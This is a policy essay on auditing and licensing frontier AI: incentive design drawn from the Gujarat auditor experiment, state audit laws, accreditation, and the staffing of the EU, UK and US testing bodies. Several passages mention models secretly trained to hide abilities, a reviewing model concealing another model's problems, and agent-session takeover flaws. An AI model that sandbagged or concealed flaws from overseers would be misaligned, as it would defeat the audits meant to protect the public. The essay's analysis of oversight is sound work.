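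The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. Many factories paid less than honest measurements would have cost, so their auditors could make a profit only by skipping some of the work.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories over two years. They left 240 under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the tests. Engineers visited a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

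Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

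The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This modest reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A simple calculation suggests why the changes might work best together. Let *G* be what an auditor gains by pleasing the client, *q* the chance that someone rechecks the audit, *d* the chance that a recheck exposes a false report, and *L* the auditor's loss if it is exposed. Lying benefits the auditor when *G* is greater than the expected loss, *qdL*.

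Suppose an AI auditor can keep a $2 million contract by filing a false report, and an overseer rechecks one audit in five. If a recheck exposes a false report 90 percent of the time, the loss from getting caught has to exceed about $11 million to deter lying. If a recheck succeeds only 25 percent of the time, the loss has to exceed $40 million, which few AI evaluators could pay. Random assignment and central payment reduce the gain from lying. When the company can't decide who gets next year's contract, the auditor gains almost nothing from a false report, and even weak rechecks may be enough to deter one.

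In Gujarat, *d* was high because two people who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers. Some AI audits could be checked in a similar way. A second team could rerun a hacking test on a stored copy of the model, or halt another 300 jobs to see whether they stopped in time. But two honest teams could disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability, and an overseer could hardly punish an auditor for disagreeing with the second team.

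Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors with interchangeable skills, while the United States has few frontier developers and only a handful of organizations that can examine them well. With four qualified auditors, a random draw would assign a company the same auditor as the year before a quarter of the time. A company could also reward a lenient auditor with other work, so random assignment would need to be combined with a ban on such work.

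Gujarat's auditors compared their pollution readings with a legal limit, and the regulator could close a factory that exceeded it. No law sets a maximum level of risk for a frontier model. The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that changing who pays AI auditors would make them more honest, but much weaker evidence that it would make AI companies safer.

### What state laws require

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that has passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier AI developers, and the requirement doesn't take effect until January 1, 2028.

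Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, covers large frontier developers, using the same thresholds for revenue and computing power as California's SB 53. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act and how good its internal controls are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum fine for skipping the audit at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues put the price of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so the first fine could be less than the price of a thorough audit.

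The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the company chooses the auditor, and no state office has to approve the choice.

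It isn't clear what counts as a "financial interest". The phrase would cover an auditor's shares in the developer, but it might not cover a joint business group like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic, because two companies can profit from working together without either owning part of the other.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet has a point, because auditors must decide whether a company "substantially complied" with rules that the company wrote. Suppose the developer of Larch promises in its published safety framework to test for biological risks "well before" each release, and the tests finish the night before. The auditor must judge whether that is substantial compliance.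 But auditors in every field make judgments like this, and the Illinois law at least requires AI auditors to explain their methods and any important departures they find.

WTOP News also reported that New York's RAISE Act requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough to qualify. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois requirement as unique, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds no equivalent in New York or California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares Illinois with the amended version of the New York law and also treats the audit as new, and the law firms are probably right about this.

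California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry, and from January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls comply with California law. Senate Bill 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade, the "independent verification organization", for auditors that show the state they have the expertise to assess AI risks.

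| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Who can do the audit | Anyone with "demonstrated competence" | Registered auditors only, from 2029 |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest on either side | No financial, business, employment or other interest likely to impair objectivity |
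| Main penalty | Fines for the company | Removal of the auditor from the registry |

The California and Illinois laws each contain provisions the other lacks, and they may conflict over what records auditors can keep. California requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Illinois lets a company forbid its auditor from copying or removing documents, or from taking notes. An audit firm that wanted one audit to satisfy both states would have to negotiate what it could keep.

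California offers companies an incentive to have an audit voluntarily. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could encourage more audits, but also lead companies to look for the auditor least likely to find anything, unless judges read the reports closely.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both California laws because they could add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

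Newsom soon wanted to go further. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, required officials to publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and to meet an earlier registry deadline of December 1, 2027. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), on November 18 Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts, who called for mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and use. The legislature would have to pass a law to put the recommendations into effect.

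### Accreditation and the firms that sell it

Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors if someone knows what to test them on. California's registry doesn't screen for competence. Auditors register by giving their contact details, certifications, services and standard procedures. Customers can then see who is in the market, but registration is little evidence of skill. The state will have to decide what expertise to require of verification organizations, and those criteria will matter much more than registration.

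Some credentials already exist. Accredited firms certify organizations that meet ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate meant that Anthropic had procedures for identifying and managing AI risks, but not that every test environment was sealed, as the incidents of 2026 showed. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has offered a credential in AI auditing since 2025 to people who already hold an audit qualification.

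The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main body for US accountants, has partnered with AIUC, a startup that wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Their offering combines certification under that standard with a SOC 2 examination, a common check of a company's controls over security and data. Desai reports that it includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This would be an improvement on an annual certificate, because an agent can change a great deal in a year.

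Everyone involved has a commercial interest. The AICPA's members perform SOC 2 examinations. AIUC sells insurance for AI agents as well as promoting its standard, and Desai praised the offering while running a firm in the same market. AIUC has reasons to be both strict and lenient, since an insurer loses money if it covers a dangerous product but also wants to sign up customers. The risk of losses may keep its standards rigorous for common failures, such as an agent that gives customers false refunds. It would do less for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed anything an insurer could pay.

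These credentials mainly suit businesses that build or use AI products. None of them tests whether an auditor can tell when a frontier model is deliberately underperforming. An accreditor could test this by giving candidates several models, some secretly trained to hide an ability, and counting how many of those the candidates identify.

### Cooling-off periods

California's registry law bars auditors from assigning anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for its subject at the audited company. It also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. According to CalMatters' summary, a June version of the bill also barred people from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it.

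That ban on job talks would do the field very little harm and deals with the most obvious temptation. A long cooling-off period would do more harm. For example, the best judge of Larch's safeguards might be the engineer who designed an earlier version of them and left six months ago. The 12-month rule would bar her from auditing those safeguards, though she could still audit another company. So few people work on independent evaluation that every such exclusion matters, but letting her audit her own design would be worse.

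Sarbanes-Oxley's one-year rule applies to auditors who go to work for a client, but only in top financial jobs. A similar rule for AI could cover jobs running the controls that the person had just audited, and leave auditors free to take research posts elsewhere.

### Who should pay

Even an honest auditor can depend on a client. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR didn't take payment for its Hugging Face investigation, but its need for access creates a milder version of the conflict of interest that money created for Andersen.

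Charities can pay for some of this work, but they may not want to fund annual audits of some of the world's richest companies indefinitely. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. Compulsory fees would provide one. Developers could pay into a pool in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could use the money to hire the auditors, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat.

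Newsom's panel asked the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them. It also proposed a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service. The surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than a quick one, so a flat charge on each developer would be better.

Congress has rejected a similar idea for credit rating agencies. The agencies gave top marks to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and the banks that issued the securities had chosen and paid the agencies. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead, but the final law ordered the SEC to study the idea, and issuers still choose who rates their securities. Companies that would lose control over their auditors have a strong reason to lobby against any such plan, and the public rarely takes much interest until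 after a disaster.

### An overseer of AI auditors

Newsom's panel also wants the state to license verification organizations and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. The FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Department a similar power. The PCAOB's experience suggests that the power to revoke a license isn't enough without regular inspections, because most bad audits never lead to a scandal that would reveal them.

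An inspector also needs a standard to compare an audit with. The PCAOB writes and enforces auditing standards, but an AI overseer would start with almost none. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could supply some, but it would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If it also judged whether audits were adequate, it would bring back the self-regulation under which Andersen passed review in 2001. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' regular meetings on standards may also raise antitrust concerns.

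The overseer would need the power to inspect records on the AI developer's computers. The PCAOB rarely needs a similar power because its inspectors can do most of their work by reading the accounting firm's files. An AI auditor's evidence may never leave the developer's building, especially if the developer has banned copying. To check whether Larch's auditors had tested its safeguards properly, an overseer would have to read the logs on the developer's computers and perhaps rerun some of the tests. The developer could refuse if the law gave the overseer authority only over auditors.

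## Staffing of the government bodies that test and supervise AI models

Private auditors could do much of the testing, but governments would still need staff who can recognize a bad test. The European Union's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have hired such staff. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

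| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | Can demand documents and access, order changes, restrict a model and impose fines | None, tests by agreement | None of its own, tests by agreement |
| Staff | More than 140, about 40 of them on AI safety | More than 100 technical staff at the end of 2025 | Probably a few dozen at most |
| Yearly budget | Part of the European Commission's budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
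| Typical pay | Roughly €4,000–6,000 a month for contract specialists, before allowances | About £65,000–145,000 a year in job adverts | Up to about $197,000 a year on the ordinary federal scale |
| Models tested | No compulsory evaluation announced | More than 30 by the end of 2025 | Total unclear |

In 2025, AI companies commonly advertised base salaries of $300,000 or more for research engineers, plus equity. A senior researcher who joined any of these government bodies would therefore probably take a pay cut of a third or more and lose equity that could be worth far more than the salary.

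### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models could cause harm on a large scale, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

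The Commission couldn't enforce these rules for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can now fine a provider that breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

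The office would normally start with a written request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers aren't enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. The law, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the office appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the European market.

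These powers go well beyond SB 53, but they don't amount to licensing. The developer of Larch could release it in Europe without anyone's approval, and the office would then have to build a case for withdrawing it.

### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

Providers can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. According to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. They must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal computations, its written-out reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. In auditing terms, this is gray-box access, and in places close to white-box.

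A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is already proven to be about as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find any evaluators after making reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a lot because so few people do this work. A company that offered a low fee and three weeks' notice might well find nobody, and the office would have to decide whether the company's efforts had been reasonable.

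The office also has to decide who counts as a qualified evaluator. In June 2026, eleven months after the code came out, it was still looking for experts to attend a workshop on the subject, planned for July 15 (European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026)). In the meantime, companies had been choosing evaluators without an official test of the evaluators' independence or skill.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still obey the act but can propose its own way to comply, which gives the office more material to read.

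### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent the first requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq dates the requests August 29, but August 24 must be closer, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on August 26.

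One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Another went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays what the second set covered:

- how the company stops people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- how it protects its buildings and computers
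- what access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does about their safety advice
- how it monitors a model after release

METR's 17 recommendations on gpt-oss became public because METR and OpenAI chose to publish them. The AI Office can now ask a company for a record of such recommendations even if the company would prefer to keep it private.

The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them. By early December the Commission had apparently not ordered a compulsory evaluation or fined a model provider under the act.

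It may hesitate for reasons unrelated to staffing, such as pressure from the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences, Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably influence how the rules are enforced for years.

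### How many people the EU has

Before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, more than 40 were in its safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number in the unit that evaluates models at 36. People may have left in between, or Virkkunen's figure may include staff Stan didn't count.

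The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people in total, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the Commission fills every new post and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

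The EU AI Office has been slow to fill senior jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute, while posts such as head of the safety unit stayed empty. It also lacked a lead scientific adviser long after applications had closed. That job has since gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, and a panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel gives the office access to experts it couldn't afford to employ full-time, though they can't spend every week reading company files. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside organizations that could help it build tests.

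### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The British institute began in 2023 as a government task force, and ministers let it pay more than the civil service usually does. It recruited people such as Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has no power to make developers do anything, but they give it access, partly because its tests are useful to them. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

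CAISI works in a similar way. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become a "pro-innovation, pro-science" center (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). That year, a group of its scientists who specialize in machine learning and cybersecurity found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf (NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*). An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over the computer session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, probably sooner than a formal enforcement order would have taken effect.

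Companies cooperate less when a test might delay a launch. Google confirmed to Time magazine that in 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before giving the British institute access. The AI Office could fine a company for refusing access, but the British institute can only complain, and if it does, it might lose access to the next model.

An institute that tests by agreement also can't easily tell the public what it found. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that under the unpublished American framework, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place. CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations but has stopped, and in August members of Congress asked why, according to AP.

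CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, though most of the leading developers are American. At $300,000 per person including overhead, $10 million would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding. A developer that has to wait for a government review has a reason to want the reviewer adequately staffed.

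### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job, which he held for four days.

Accounts differ on why the department chose someone else over Burns. The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring paperwork, but it does not give his work for Anthropic as the reason. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

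There is a reasonable case against appointing someone like Burns. Giving up shares removes a financial interest, but the director could still have friends at Anthropic or hope to go back. Rival companies would also have to hand their unreleased models to a former employee of a competitor.

The usual remedy is recusal, in which an official stays out of decisions about a former employer. US ethics rules normally require this for a year after the official leaves that employer, unless the agency gives permission. Recusal works well at an agency that deals with hundreds of companies. At CAISI it would have kept Burns out of the review of Fable and Mythos in June, probably the most important case of the year. If the rule had covered OpenAI too, the director would have had no say over two of the largest American developers.

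But the reported objection seems to have been more about Anthropic than about industry ties in general. The administration's first AI czar, David Sacks, was a technology investor, and the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court. A rule against hiring people who recently worked at AI companies would at least apply equally to every company, but nobody has published one for CAISI.

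Chris Fall, who became director of CAISI, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He knew how to manage scientists and had no obvious stake in an AI company, but he hadn't built frontier models. A director with that background depends more on the staff to notice when a developer's explanation doesn't make sense. Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios reported, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has since also served as acting director of CAISI.

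Testers need independence from policymakers as well as from companies. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told AP that the move could bring the center more influence and money. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. A tester whose boss also decides AI policy has a reason to avoid awkward results, even if the tester has never worked for an AI company.

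CAISI's job so far has been to test and advise. An expert with industry ties could be acceptable in that role if the results were public and outsiders could repeat the work. Someone who can refuse a license needs stricter rules on such ties. A licensing agency could let former company researchers run the tests and write the technical report, and have officials without industry ties make the decision, but this only works if those officials understand the report. The FDA already separates its reviewers from the senior official who signs the decision.

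### How many reviewers a licensing body would need

The number of full-time reviewers is the work in a year divided by the days one person can work:

reviewers needed = (reviews per year × reviewers per review × working days per review) ÷ working days per year

Suppose ten developers each submit four models or major updates a year, and each of the 40 reviews takes ten people 21 working days, about as long as the 30 calendar days in the June executive order. After weekends, holidays, leave and training, one person has about 220 days a year for reviews. The work would then require about 38 full-time reviewers (40 × 10 × 21 ÷ 220).

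That is close to the size of the EU's safety unit, which has plenty of other work. It also leaves out managers, lawyers, inspectors and the engineers who keep the agency's computers running. The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Case | Reviews per year | Reviewers per review | Working days per review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of documents | 40 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
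| Illustration above | 40 | 10 | 21 | 38 |
| Illustration plus 500 small updates | 40, plus 500 small | 10, or 2 | 21, or 2 | 47 |
| Every significant update gets a full review | 200 | 10 | 21 | 191 |
| Three-month review by a larger team | 40 | 20 | 63 | 229 |

The number of reviewers the agency needs therefore depends more on how the law defines a new model than on almost anything else. The agency might need 47 reviewers if developers can make most changes under an approved plan, as the FDA allows for some devices, and four times as many if each significant update needs a full review.

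Reviews will probably also get longer, because better safeguards take longer to test. In December 2025 the British institute reported that its testers had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards on biology, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

#### Busy months and scarce skills

The formula gives an average, but applications won't arrive evenly. With 40 reviews a year of 30 days each, about 3.3 would be in progress on average. If applications came at random, six or more reviews would overlap about 12 percent of the time. The agency would need about 59 reviewers to staff five teams of ten throughout the year, allowing for leave, and it would still sometimes have a queue. Real applications would probably cluster more, since companies hurry to answer a rival's release. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Fable and GPT-5.6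 less than three weeks apart.

Reviewers aren't interchangeable. If each review needs a virologist for five days, 40 reviews a year would take 200 days, which one virologist could just about manage. But the agency would have to stop work on biological risk whenever that person was ill or took a job elsewhere. It would therefore need at least two virologists, and at least two people in every other narrow specialty.

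Staff turnover adds to the number of reviewers an agency needs. If a quarter of its 38 reviewers leave each year, and each replacement takes six months to become useful, the agency loses almost five working years annually. It should therefore hire about 43 people to get the work of 38.

#### What the reviewers would cost

At $300,000 each, 38 reviewers would cost about $11.4 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. Paying enough to compete with AI companies might double that to about $23 million, or $570,000 per review. The FDA charges several times as much for one drug application, and training a frontier model costs far more. The obstacle to paying these salaries is therefore more political than economic. Legislators would have to accept that a young machine learning researcher earns more than the head of the agency, or let the agency borrow staff from universities.

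Even with more money, an agency might not find enough people quickly, because independent evaluators are scarce and the accord and the Illinois law are about to increase demand for them. An agency that hired 40 evaluators would take some of them from the organizations it hoped to rely on as auditors.

### Whether AI can do the reviewers' work

AI can probably do part of the reviewing, which would make a shortage of human reviewers matter less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved, and try again thousands of times.

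AI agents could do similar work at a licensing agency, such as rerunning a developer's hacking tests, trying thousands of ways around a filter, and searching logs for activity that no human approved. Reading logs is becoming a larger share of the job. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that older tests check only the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a huge mistake made along the way. To catch such mistakes, a person or an AI agent has to read every step.

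Deciding whether a safety case is convincing is a different kind of task, because no score shows whether the reviewer got it right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

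Sixty percent of the 92 pairs is about 55, and random guessing would match the experts on at least that many about one time in 25. With several models tested, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is higher. The August result is therefore weak evidence that any of the models had skill at this task, and the November rerun makes it weaker. The human figure isn't very high either. If experts often disagree about which safety proposal is better, two licensing officers could also disagree about the same application.

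An agency could ask several models and take a majority vote. If each model were right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the vote would need 13 models to be right 77 percent of the time. But leading models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote of 13 would be only as accurate as a vote of far fewer independent models.

*TASTE* measures judgment about research proposals, not finished safety cases with test results attached. A model might do better at finding a specific gap, such as a claim with no evidence behind it. But the newer models in the rerun did worse, so being good at mathematics or hacking doesn't guarantee that a model is a good reviewer.

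If half of the 210 person-days in each review go to running tests and reading logs, and AI cuts that half by 80 percent, each review would take 126 person-days and the agency would need 23 reviewers instead of 38. It might prefer to keep all 38 and test more thoroughly. Developers will also use AI to produce more updates and longer safety cases, and reviewing these could take up the time saved.

The agency would also have to decide whose AI to use. The most capable models come from the companies it would be regulating, and METR already had to use OpenAI's models to study an attack by OpenAI's agents. A model might miss the same problems as the one it was reviewing, or even conceal them. Using a competitor's model would reduce this risk, but a developer could object to sending its secrets through a rival's product. The agency could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model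 would be some months behind the best.

Before relying on any AI tool to review safety cases, officials could test it by planting errors in half of a set of old cases and giving the whole set to both the AI and human reviewers. If the AI found 45 of 50 missing test results but only 10 of 50 bad arguments, the agency would know that its staff still had to check the arguments.
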